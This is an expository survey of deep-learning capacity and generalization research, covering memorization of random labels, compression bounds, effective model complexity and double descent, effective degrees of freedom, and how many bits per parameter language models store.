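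Even with better constants, a bound that depends only on the network and the images cannot guarantee an error below 50% for a network that fits its training set, even when the labels are real. The same bound must also hold when the labels are random signs, where the training error is zero and the error on new data is 50%. Zhang and colleagues made a similar point about uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change an algorithm's output. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish real labels from random ones.

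*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that partly noisy labels are also a problem for generalization bounds. If 20% of CIFAR-10 labels are replaced with random classes, about 18% end up wrong. No classifier can then have an error below about 18% on new images with labels corrupted in the same way, however much data it was trained on. A network that fits its training set perfectly therefore has a gap of at least about 18 points between its training error and its error on these new images, and no correct bound on that gap can be smaller.

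### Real patterns before noise

A network that can memorize random labels may still learn real data differently. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 different starting points. With real data, the network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run. With noise images, accuracy varied from image to image no more than chance would produce. Real datasets contain easy examples that follow shared patterns, while noise images are all about equally hard.

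They then corrupted some of the labels and followed training over time. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. They measured the complexity of the learned function by the share of images whose predicted class changed when each pixel was altered by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. This share rose sharply as the network went from learning real patterns to fitting the wrong labels.

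Arpit and colleagues also qualified the conclusion about regularizers, finding that dropout in particular slowed the memorization of random labels without lowering accuracy on real data, though it did not make memorization impossible.

Later work confirms that what a network memorizes is specific to its training points. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how much information a network's predictions contain about the noisy labels beyond what the true classes provide. This quantity rose on the training images as the network memorized the labels, but stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn noise.

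Their experiments also show why the labels must be random rather than always wrong. When they gave every MNIST training image an incorrect label, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A label that is always wrong carries information about the right one, so the network learned which class to avoid.

The order of learning can reverse on other tasks. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic problems memorized the noisy labels faster than the clean ones, and accuracy on new problems improved only much later. This happened with three optimizers. In photographs, simple patterns such as color and texture predict many labels, but a network may take longer to find a rule of arithmetic than to memorize a list of answers.

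Even when a network learns real patterns before it memorizes noise, stopping training before it memorizes the noise is not always best. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports experiments that mixed cleanly labeled images with randomly labeled images of cats and dogs. At the two larger capacities tested, the deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after memorizing all the random labels.

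### What networks learn from random labels

A network trained on random labels still learns something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for normally distributed inputs, the weights of the first layer end up with the same principal components as the data. Principal components are the perpendicular directions that account for the variation in a set of vectors. The proof uses the symmetry of the random labels and starting weights, which have no preferred direction, so only the shape of the data can influence how the trained weights spread out on average. Experiments on photographs showed the same alignment.

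Training on random labels can speed up later learning. Maennel and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 other images. It learned the new images faster than a network trained from scratch, whether their labels were real or random. They rescaled the weights between the two stages, so larger weights could not explain the speedup. In a smaller network, drawing new first-layer filters from a distribution with the same variances and correlations as the trained filters reproduced nearly all of the speedup. The benefit therefore came from what the network had learned about the statistics of the images, not from the labels it had memorized.

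With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the same procedure slowed later learning. Many ReLU units in the later layers had become so specialized that they no longer responded to new images, which reduced the capacity available for the second task. Widening the network eased the problem.

Random labels leave a network's output largely undetermined away from the training points. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels. The networks all gave the same answers on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed much less.

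### Does a preference for simple solutions explain the result?

Zhang and colleagues ended by arguing that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous models are simple. They kept this position in a 2021 update, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replied that such measures had existed for decades. Rademacher complexity and the VC dimension penalize a network for everything it could fit, while other bounds penalize it only for the function it learned.

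The simplest of these assigns every function h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2N)).

If the prior P gives larger weights to networks with shorter descriptions, a network h that compresses to C bits has ln(1/P(h)) of at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. Its compressed size can therefore be used as a measure of its complexity.

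Suppose a network fits 50,000 real labels perfectly and compresses to one kilobyte (8,000 bits). With δ = 0.05, the bound on its error is 24%. If the labels are random, the bit-counting limit means the compressed file must almost always be at least 166,000 bits long, the length of the labels it reproduces. The bound is then at least 107%. Unlike the VC bound, this one differs between the two cases, and computing it doesn't require counting weights. Storing the small Inception network's weights uncompressed at 32 bits each would give a bound of about 1,900%.

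Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters. By the formula above, a network with no training errors would have to compress to about 4,000 bits to get the same bound.

Wilson also argued that neural networks are not special in this respect. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise, but if the penalty on its coefficients grows with their degree, it fits simple data with a simple curve. Gaussian processes, a much older kind of model, give similar results when trained on partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. Zhang and colleagues had already found something similar with kernel methods, which fit the labels exactly by solving a system of linear equations. One such model had a test error of 1.2% on MNIST.

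Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the classical theory fails here, but they doubt that simplicity provides the missing explanation. The same solution can have a short description in one code and a long one in another. A compression bound is therefore tight only if the data happen to have solutions with short descriptions in the chosen code. The classical theorems about small classes of functions do not need this assumption about the world. The kernel results of Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty, since preprocessing the MNIST images halved the test error but increased the norm of the solution, a common measure of simplicity, from about 220 to 390.

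This objection weakens the explanation more than the bound. The theorem holds for any code fixed before seeing the data, so a small compressed file is evidence that the network it encodes will do well on new data. The theorem does not explain why networks that compress so well can classify photographs, or why training finds them.

Part of the answer may lie in the architecture. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. If random weights fit a dataset with probability p, finding a fit by guessing weights at random takes 1/p attempts on average, which is feasible only when a simple function fits the data. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which guessing found networks that did about as well on new data as those trained by gradient descent. The bias toward simplicity therefore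 need not come from the training algorithm.

### From fitting random labels to effective size

A network that fits N random real-valued targets has an effective size of at least N parameters, but for two-way labels the figure is only N/2, so the 50,000 random signs correspond to 25,000 weights. Ten-way labels hold more information, 166,000 bits in all. A threshold unit stores two bits per weight at capacity, and at that rate the ten-way labels correspond to about 83,000 weights, or 5% of the small Inception network's actual number.

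This is a lower limit for the architecture and the training procedure together. AlexNet could no longer fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, although its number of weights stayed the same. The result also depends on the images. Attri and Guth's network fit random pixels more easily than random labels on photographs in some settings and less easily in others.

The inference does not apply to a network trained on real labels. Arpit and colleagues defined effective capacity as the set of all functions that a training procedure can reach on some dataset. Fitting random labels shows that this set is large, but training on real labels produces only one function in it. Hu and colleagues compare an architecture to a container, whose capacity limits how much knowledge it can hold and does not depend on what it holds after training.

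A rough calculation suggests how different the two amounts can be. The small Inception network fitted all its training images when trained on true labels, and it classified 85.8% of new images correctly. Suppose its general rule was also right on 85.8% of the training images, so that it had to memorize the other 7,100 or so. Recording which images these were, and their correct classes, takes about 52,000 bits, less than a third of what the random labels require. Storing the rule takes additional space, which this calculation can't estimate.

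The weights also differ. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the test with several kinds of network and compares the rank of their weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions a matrix uses. The inner layers had low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. The same architecture, with the same number of weights, thus used more of its capacity when it had to memorize.

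The experiment also does not give an upper limit on capacity, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images and the networks that fitted random labels for all of them might have fitted many more. To find a network's capacity, researchers have to increase the number of points until training fails.

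## The largest training set a trained network can fit

Increasing the number of points until training fails gives a network's effective model complexity (EMC), which Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, defined formally:

EMC = the largest N for which the average of Error_S(T(S)) is at most ε.

S is a random training set of N labeled points, T is the training procedure, T(S) is the classifier it produces from S, and Error_S is the share of points in S that this classifier gets wrong. The average is over random draws of S. Nakkiran and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1 and said they had no principled way to choose it.

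The effective model complexity (EMC) depends on the whole training procedure T, not just the architecture, so training the same network for longer raises it. A network can also fit true labels by learning the rule behind them, so only the EMC on random labels measures how much the network can memorize.

### Double descent

Nakkiran and colleagues used the EMC to explain an odd pattern in test error, the error on new data. Classical statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, because very small models miss real patterns and very large ones fit the noise in the training labels. In many experiments, however, test error rises to a peak and then falls again as the model keeps growing. Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to this pattern in 2018 and called it double descent. According to *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson,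 2020), Opper and colleagues had described it as early as 1989.

The peak in test error usually sits at the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit its training set and the EMC is about N. Nakkiran and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, with different numbers of filters per layer. Each version made 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 images, 15% of which had wrong labels. Test error peaked near the width at which training error reached zero, then fell as the networks became wider. With correct labels, test error plateaued at the threshold instead of peaking. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, test error peaked even with correct labels.

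Making the training set harder to fit, whether with more wrong labels or with randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, moved the peak toward larger models. The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't depend on the true labels or the training procedure, so neither can predict where the peak will be.

Training a network longer can also take it across the threshold. In a sufficiently large ResNet18, test error fell early in training, rose around the point where the network began to fit every label, and then fell again. Medium-sized networks that could barely fit the training set did best when training stopped early.

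More data can even make results worse, because increasing N can move a network from well above the threshold back to it. Some sizes of transformer trained to translate German into English did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. A range of convolutional networks did no better with four times as many images.

Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that raising the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above N, and may raise it when the two are close. They could not say how wide this critical range is, so the hypothesis is hard to refute near the edges of the range. Stopping training at the best moment usually removes the peak in test error, although Nakkiran and colleagues found an exception on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally does not appear when researchers measure how language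 models improve with size.

### Why the peak is at the threshold

Linear regression has the same peak, and there the cause is easy to calculate. Suppose the training labels contain random errors with variance σ², the features are independent and normally distributed, and least squares chooses the smallest coefficients whenever several choices fit. On average, the label errors then add

σ² · W/(N − W − 1)

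to the squared error on new inputs if W is below N − 1, and σ² · N/(W − N − 1) if W is above N + 1. With 100 points, this is 1.0σ² for 50 coefficients, 10σ² for 90, 98σ² for 98, 11σ² for 110 and 0.1σ² for 1,000.

At the threshold, only one setting of the coefficients fits the data, and it must reproduce every error in the labels, even if that requires extreme coefficients. A larger model has many settings that fit, and the one with the smallest coefficients spreads each error over many of them. The formula also shows that more data can increase the added error. For a model with 100 coefficients, it is 1.0σ² with 50 points and 10σ² with 90. The formula leaves out the error from patterns the model fails to capture, which can still be large when W is far above N.

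If the peak in test loss comes from relying on a single fragile fit, averaging many fits should shrink it. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested this on convolutional networks of different widths. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and sampled others by adding random noise to each training step, which approximates drawing weights from the Bayesian posterior. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels randomized, the ordinary networks had a pronounced peak in test loss, but the average prediction of the sampled networks did not.

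The contrast was greater when all the labels were random. At one width near the threshold, an ordinary network was confidently wrong on new images, with a test loss of 8.66. The averaged prediction was properly uncertain. Its loss was 2.303, or ln 10, the same as the loss from giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Some of this difference may come from weaker memorization rather than averaging, because sampling does not force each network to fit every training label. Averaging ordinary networks also helped. With 20% label noise, averaging at least 32 of them eliminated the increase in test error from width 8 to width 10.

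### Searching for the limit

Nakkiran and colleagues mostly inferred the threshold from curves of training error. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues searched for the limit directly by retraining on ever larger samples, with new images and new starting weights for every attempt. After a failure, they tried three more times with different random seeds, in case it was due to chance. They required 100% training accuracy, which is much stricter than a tolerance of 0.1, but requiring 98% gave similar results.

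A network can also fail to fit a sample because its training stopped too soon. To rule this out, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues checked that the gradient over the whole sample was close to zero and that the training loss had stopped falling for ten passes through the data. They also required every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to be above −0.01, because a clearly negative eigenvalue would mean that the loss still curved downward in some direction. These checks show that training had reached a minimum. Better minima may exist, but if ordinary training cannot reach them, the network does not fit the data in practice.

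Large networks need a lot of data for this test, because the EMC of a network that fits every available image is unknown. Allerbo and Schön (2026) object in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* that the EMC is often impossible to compute for overparameterized models. To get enough data, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues generated 20 million synthetic photographs in ten classes. They also used standard image collections and tables of data on forests, incomes and credit. They tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The experiments took about 3,000 GPU hours.

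### What trained networks can fit

Networks trained on random labels fitted significantly fewer images than they had weights, and the number of images they fitted grew roughly in proportion to W. A linear model with real-valued targets fits one point per weight, so by this measure trained networks use their weights less efficiently. In one experiment, convolutional networks with 8-bit weights fitted one random label for every four weights. A ten-way label holds 3.3 bits, so a million such weights would store about 830,000 bits of labels. A threshold unit stores two bits per weight and would need 415,000 weights to store as much. By this comparison, the networks' effective parameter count is about 42% of the actual one.

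With true labels, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had weights, while fully connected networks did not. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way made no difference to fully connected networks, but it reduced the number of images that convolutional networks could fit, because they rely on neighboring pixels being related. Convolutional networks also fitted the most images per weight when the labels were random, so learning the real patterns explains only part of their advantage.

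When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, larger ones, true labels became easier to fit and random labels became harder. They suggest that a small number of random classes forces a network to give the same label to many unrelated images. The random-label result is surprising in terms of bits, because a random label holds 6.6 bits with 100 classes and only one bit with two. A network that fits more randomly labeled points with 100 classes than with two therefore stores more than 6.6 times as many bits, and an effective size based only on the number of points misses most of this difference.

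With true labels, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of images, fitted more images than full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every step. This was unexpected because researchers often describe the randomness of small batches as a restraint on the network. The advantage disappeared with random labels, which suggests that stochastic training finds better rules but does not increase how much the network can memorize.

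Other changes to the procedure had mixed effects:

- Weight decay lowered the EMC, as did label smoothing, which trains a network toward slightly less certain labels.
- Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss, improved test accuracy without lowering the EMC.
- Adding layers raised the EMC more per weight than widening the existing ones.
- Training a smaller set of numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into the full set of weights, fitted more images per trained parameter.

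Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also calculated the percentage by which each network's EMC on true labels exceeded its EMC on random ones. Networks with larger percentages had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones. This makes sense because a network that fits many more true labels than it can memorize must get the rest right by a rule, and a rule that works on extra training images should usually work on test images. The correlations cover only a few kinds of networks, though, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that they tested many factors without studying any one of them in depth.

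### How the limit grows with size

More recent experiments broadly support linear growth. Attri and Guth trained convolutional networks of eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a fixed batch size, the width needed to fit N images grew roughly like N^0.4 when the labels were random, and like N^0.5 to N^0.7 when the pixels were random. The number of weights W in such a network grows roughly with the square of its width, so the number of images it can fit grows roughly like W^1.25 with random labels and like W^0.7 to W with random pixels. These exponents lie on both sides of 1, and they are rough because Attri and Guth stopped training after 100 passes through the data, so a small network that needed longer counted as a failure.

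*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the amount small transformers stored when trained on random labels grew linearly with W across six model sizes, with an R² of 0.999. Each measurement was the most a model stored on any of eight dataset sizes, so the true limits may be somewhat higher.

Training a separate network on random labels takes a lot of compute. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substitute that takes less, an extra output module that learns random labels while the rest of the network trains on the true ones. On 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, the module's accuracy correlated strongly with the accuracy of whole networks of the same widths trained only on random labels. If the module is large enough, its accuracy depends mainly on the network it is attached to.

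### Counting how far the fit follows the labels

Statisticians have long counted a model's effective parameters by its degrees of freedom, which can be computed whether or not the model fits its data exactly. The degrees of freedom are the sum, over all training points, of the rate at which the model's output at a point changes with that point's own label. For ordinary linear regression with W coefficients and more than W points, the sum is W.

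Ridge regression adds a penalty, z times the sum of the squared coefficients, to the squared error. Its outputs are a fixed matrix times the list of labels, and the degrees of freedom are the trace of that matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries:

degrees of freedom = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + … + λ_W/(λ_W + z).

The λ's are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, where X is the table of features with one row per point. Guyon and colleagues used the same kind of sum to estimate the capacity of their digit classifiers.

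For example, a model with two coefficients can be trained on two points with features (3, 0) and (0, 1), which give eigenvalues of 9 and 1. Without a penalty, the model fits any two targets exactly and has two degrees of freedom. With a penalty of z = 1, its outputs are 0.9 times the first target and 0.5 times the second, so it has 1.4 degrees of freedom. It then fits no nonzero target exactly, so its capacity for real-valued targets is zero. But if the targets are +1 and −1 and only the sign has to be right, it still fits both points. Raising z to 1,000 reduces the degrees of freedom to about 0.01, and the signs are still right.

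The same model therefore has a size of 0, 1.4 or 2, depending on the definition. The degrees of freedom measure how strongly the outputs follow the labels, while memorization capacity depends on whether the outputs follow them closely enough to pass a test. The two measures also differ for large models, because any procedure that reproduces all N real-valued training labels has exactly N degrees of freedom, whether it has N parameters or a thousand times as many.

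### Degrees of freedom of small networks

Neural networks have no fixed matrix that maps labels to outputs, but we can change some labels, retrain and see how the outputs respond. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, did this for networks with one hidden layer and binary labels. They flipped 10% of the labels at a time until they had flipped every label once, and repeated this many times. Each point's contribution to the effective degrees of freedom was the slope of a line relating the network's output to the label.

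A network with d inputs and h hidden units has (d + 2)h + 1 weights, including biases. The table gives the measured degrees of freedom for 200 points whose labels were unrelated to the inputs.

| Inputs | Hidden units | Weights | Binary inputs, weight decay 0.01 | Binary inputs, weight decay 0.1 | Continuous inputs, weight decay 0.01 | Continuous inputs, weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
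| 2 | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 39.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 21 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| 8 | 10 | 101 | 124.2 | 59.3 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

The measured effective parameter count of the network with 101 weights ranges from 59 to 178. With two binary inputs, the count cannot exceed four, because there are only four possible input combinations and the network must give the same output each time one recurs. With eight continuous inputs and weak decay, the count is well above the number of weights. When a label flips, a network with 178 degrees of freedom on 200 points moves its output, on average, 89% of the way to the new label, so it comes close to memorizing random labels at almost two points per weight.

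Zhou and Landsittel compared this with a count based on how much better a network explains its training labels than labels it has not seen. For the 101-weight network with continuous inputs and weak decay, the second method gave 404 parameters for 200 data points. The two methods agreed much better when the network suited the data. On records of 189 births, a network with ten hidden units that predicted low birth weight from the mother's weight and her history of premature labor had 9.3 degrees of freedom by the first method and 8.8 by the second. With all eight predictors, the counts were 125 and 270. The 9.3 does not account for the search for the best predictors, which can also fit noise.

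### Counting parameters on new inputs

Every model that fits its training labels exactly has N degrees of freedom, so the usual count cannot explain why test error falls beyond the threshold. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, therefore measured the count on new inputs. Many models predict a weighted sum of the training labels, and their effective number of parameters on new inputs is N times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over those inputs. For example, a method that averages the k nearest training labels gives each a weight of 1/k, so its count is N/k, although it has no parameters to train.

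For the linear regression with 100 points and random features described earlier, the counts are as follows.

| Coefficients | Error added by label noise | Parameters on training inputs | Parameters on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0σ² | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 10σ² | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 11σ² | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 1.0σ² | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.1σ² | 100 | 11 |

The effective parameter count stops growing at 100 when measured on training inputs. It peaks at the threshold and then falls when measured on new inputs, so a model with 1,000 coefficients behaves like a small one.

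Curth and colleagues argue that double descent in such models comes from adding parameters in two different ways and plotting both on one axis. In the earlier experiments with decision trees, researchers first grew a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more full-grown trees. Test error followed an ordinary curve for each kind of growth, and the peak appeared where they switched from one to the other. Switching earlier moved the peak or removed it. In linear regression, once W exceeds N, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to combining the W features into N new ones without using the labels, then fitting N coefficients. Adding features improves the combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at N. When test error was plotted against the effective parameter count on new inputs, the curve was U-shaped again.

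Allerbo and Schön point out that this count is close to being defined by the test error. The table supports this, since the added error in its second column is the last column multiplied by σ²/N. A plot of error against such a count must therefore fold up to some extent. They propose a different measure, one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two inputs, using gradient features for neural networks. It is 0 if every input has the same features and 1 if the features of different inputs are perpendicular, in which case the model can fit each point independently of the rest. Because this measure runs from 0 to 1, it does not give an equivalent number of parameters.

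Curth and colleagues left neural networks to future work. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended their count of effective parameters to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that larger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions on new images, even as they fit the training set completely.

### Counting parameters by curvature

Maddox and colleagues applied the ridge formula to neural networks, using the eigenvalues of the training loss's Hessian as the λ's. As in Guyon and colleagues' formula, sharply curved directions count as nearly one parameter each and flat ones as almost none. Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 weights to separate 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. Moving the weights a distance of about 10 in the 500 flattest directions barely changed the classifier, while moving them only 0.1 in the three most curved directions shifted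 its boundary substantially.

Maddox and colleagues then computed this effective dimension for ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. Among networks with near-zero training loss, both effective dimension and test loss fell as width increased. Wilson similarly describes the larger models in the second descent as more compressible. Because Maddox and colleagues used only 100 eigenvalues for each ResNet, the effective dimension could not exceed 100, so it can rank the networks but doesn't measure their size.

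Maddox and colleagues reported that the effective dimension of a linear model followed the peak in test error for a regression with 200 points, but Curth and colleagues object that it does not decrease once W exceeds N. The formula supports this objection when z and the scale of the features stay fixed, because adding a feature to a least-squares model can raise the eigenvalues but never lower them. In classifiers, the effective dimension can also fall because the usual loss becomes flatter as a network grows more confident in its labels.

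The effective dimension also depends on how the network is parameterized. Suppose a single ReLU unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 exactly fits one point at x = 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 1² + 1² = 2, and with z = 1 the effective dimension is 0.67. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one leaves the function unchanged, but raises the eigenvalue to 4.25 and the effective dimension to 0.81. Maddox and colleagues therefore compared only networks with the same parameterization. When the weights are chosen freely, such a rescaling doesn't affect the number of points a network can fit, because it doesn't change which labels the network can produce. But gradient descent takes different steps after the rescaling, so the EMC can still change.

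## How many bits language models store per parameter

Researchers who study sequence models measure capacity in bits and divide it by the number of weights, W. Counting fitted points works for a classifier, because each image has one label that the network gets either right or wrong, but it works badly for a language model, which predicts every token of a text from thousands of possible tokens and seldom learns a large dataset perfectly. The measure should count a memorized page for more than a memorized word and give partial credit for a half-learned page.

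### From loss to stored bits

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on the token that actually follows is −log₂p, where p is the probability it gave that token. This is also the number of bits a compression program with access to the model would need to record the token. A token with a probability of ½ takes one bit, and a token the model was certain of takes none.

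Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this link between prediction and compression to measure storage. They trained models on N sequences of S tokens and drew every token at random from a vocabulary of V. Without a model, these data take N·S·log₂V bits to write down. With the model, they take only as many bits as its total loss, so

stored bits = N·S·log₂V − total loss in bits.

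Because the tokens are random, the whole saving comes from memorization. The capacity is the largest saving over all dataset sizes.

Suppose a network has 300 weights and the vocabulary has 8 tokens. Each token then holds 3 bits, and a sequence of four tokens holds 12. Training on three datasets might give these results:

| Sequences | Bits in the data | Loss per token, in bits | Total loss, in bits | Stored bits | Stored bits per weight |
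|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 200 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 2,400 | 1.75 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 3.3 |

The smallest dataset does not fill the network. Beyond 100 sequences, the loss rises but the number of stored bits stays the same, so the capacity is 1,000 bits, or 3.3 bits per weight. Confident mistakes reduce the total. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 1/1,024, the loss on that token is 10 bits instead of 3.

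The bit-counting limit also applies to partly learned data, so a network with 16-bit weights can store at most 16 bits per weight.

### Recurrent networks

An early measurement came from Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at every step and feeding its hidden units' outputs back in. Collins and colleagues gave each network a random binary input and trained it to produce a random two-way label a few steps later. If the network gets a share p of N labels right, it has stored

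N · (1 + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)) bits.

For 1,000 labels, this is 1,000 bits at 100% accuracy, 531 at 90% and 0 at 50%, which is guessing.

An automatic tuner chose the number of labels along with the learning rate and other settings, trying more than 1,000 combinations for each network size. The best number of labels was usually close to the number of stored bits, so the best networks got nearly every label right. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, W, over several orders of magnitude. The networks stored 3 to 6 bits per weight, about 5 on average.

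The type of recurrent network made little difference. Networks with gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, stored slightly less than plain ones, although they were far easier to train on difficult tasks. ReLU units lowered the capacity to about 3.5 bits per weight. Running the network for a few more steps raised the capacity, but the gain soon leveled off. Koiran and Sontag's upper bound on the VC dimension of recurrent networks grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it does not predict this leveling off.

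Five binary labels per weight is well above the perceptron's two, and six times the 0.83 bits per weight that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' convolutional networks stored. Collins and colleagues' extensive tuning may explain part of the difference. They estimated that their experiments took thousands of years of processor time, and they still could not claim to have trained any model perfectly.

### Facts in synthetic biographies

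It is more useful for a language model to store facts than random labels. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random name, birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They wrote these facts up as short biographies in English and trained models on them from scratch.

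Each person's attributes hold 47.6 bits. The birth date accounts for 16 of them, because there are 67,200 possible dates. Names add a little more. Even a perfect model cannot predict whose biography comes next, so it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the N names in the dataset. Compared with spreading it over all 160 million possible names, this saves log₂(160 million/N) bits per person. For 3.3 million people, that is 5.6 bits, which brings the total to about 53 bits per person.

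Allen-Zhu and Li summed the loss only over tokens that carry facts, because a stock phrase such as "was born on" is not knowledge. The theorem behind their measure gives the minimum number of bits a model must store to reach its loss.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" reports experiments on versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 1 million and 500 million weights. When training showed each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words, the best models of every size stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per weight. If a dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per weight, the model learned it almost perfectly. A model with 88 million weights can therefore learn about 3.3 million biographies of about 48 bits each. When training showed each fact only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight.

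The models could also use most of what they stored. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions about half of the people, such as when a person was born, and then asked about the other half. Accuracy fell much only in models at the limit of their capacity, where it dropped by a factor of about 1.2.

Network design had surprisingly little effect. After 1,000 exposures, models without any feed-forward layers stored as much per weight as the others, so attention layers can hold facts too, but after 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, stored less per weight than ordinary models by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures, despite using only 8.8% of their weights for each token.

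The rest of the training data mattered much more. When seven-eighths of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Marking each useful biography with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Capacity did not fall when the same seven-eighths instead repeated the biographies of a thousand people.

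### Random strings

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on random token sequences instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits. The models had one to eight layers and between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters, with five random initializations for each combination of model and dataset size.

Any model with enough capacity could memorize a small dataset. As the dataset grew, the number of bits a model stored rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million weights reached 25.1 million bits, the information in about 35,700 sequences. Models stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight at half precision (16-bit weights) and 3.83 at full precision (32-bit weights). Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 at half precision.

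These values are lower limits because models might store more with better training. One model stored nearly the same amount across datasets of very different sizes, but about 18% less with 4 million sequences and about 45% less with 8 million. Morris and colleagues expected the amounts stored at those two sizes to rise with longer training.

A model can predict much of a real text without having seen it, so the calculation needs one more step. Morris and colleagues subtracted what a reference model trained on far more data could predict, and counted only the rest as memorization. This avoids counting the ability to work out a sum as memorization of the page where it appeared. As the training set grew, models first stored more about their own training texts, then less, as they relied more on patterns that also held for other texts.

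Test loss showed double descent, rising as the number of bits in the training set approached the model's capacity and falling quickly beyond it. Nakkiran and colleagues had to infer the interpolation threshold from training error, but here the data size and the capacity are both in bits, so one can divide the first by the second. Morris and colleagues suggested that a model that can no longer store every example separately has to share information between examples, and that this leads it to general patterns.

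### Images, time series and arithmetic

The same calculation gives lower figures for other kinds of network. Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, trained a convolutional network on images of randomly placed rectangles and circles with random labels, and it stored 1.0 bit per weight. A transformer that predicts time series stored 1.7 bits per weight when it was trained to memorize random numbers. Both networks used 16-bit weights.

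A real-valued target can hold unlimited information, so Cheng counted bits by how precisely the network reproduced each target. If the targets have variance σ² and the network's mean squared error is D, each target counts for ½·log₂(σ²/D) bits. For example, if the error is one-sixteenth of the variance, each target counts for 2 bits.

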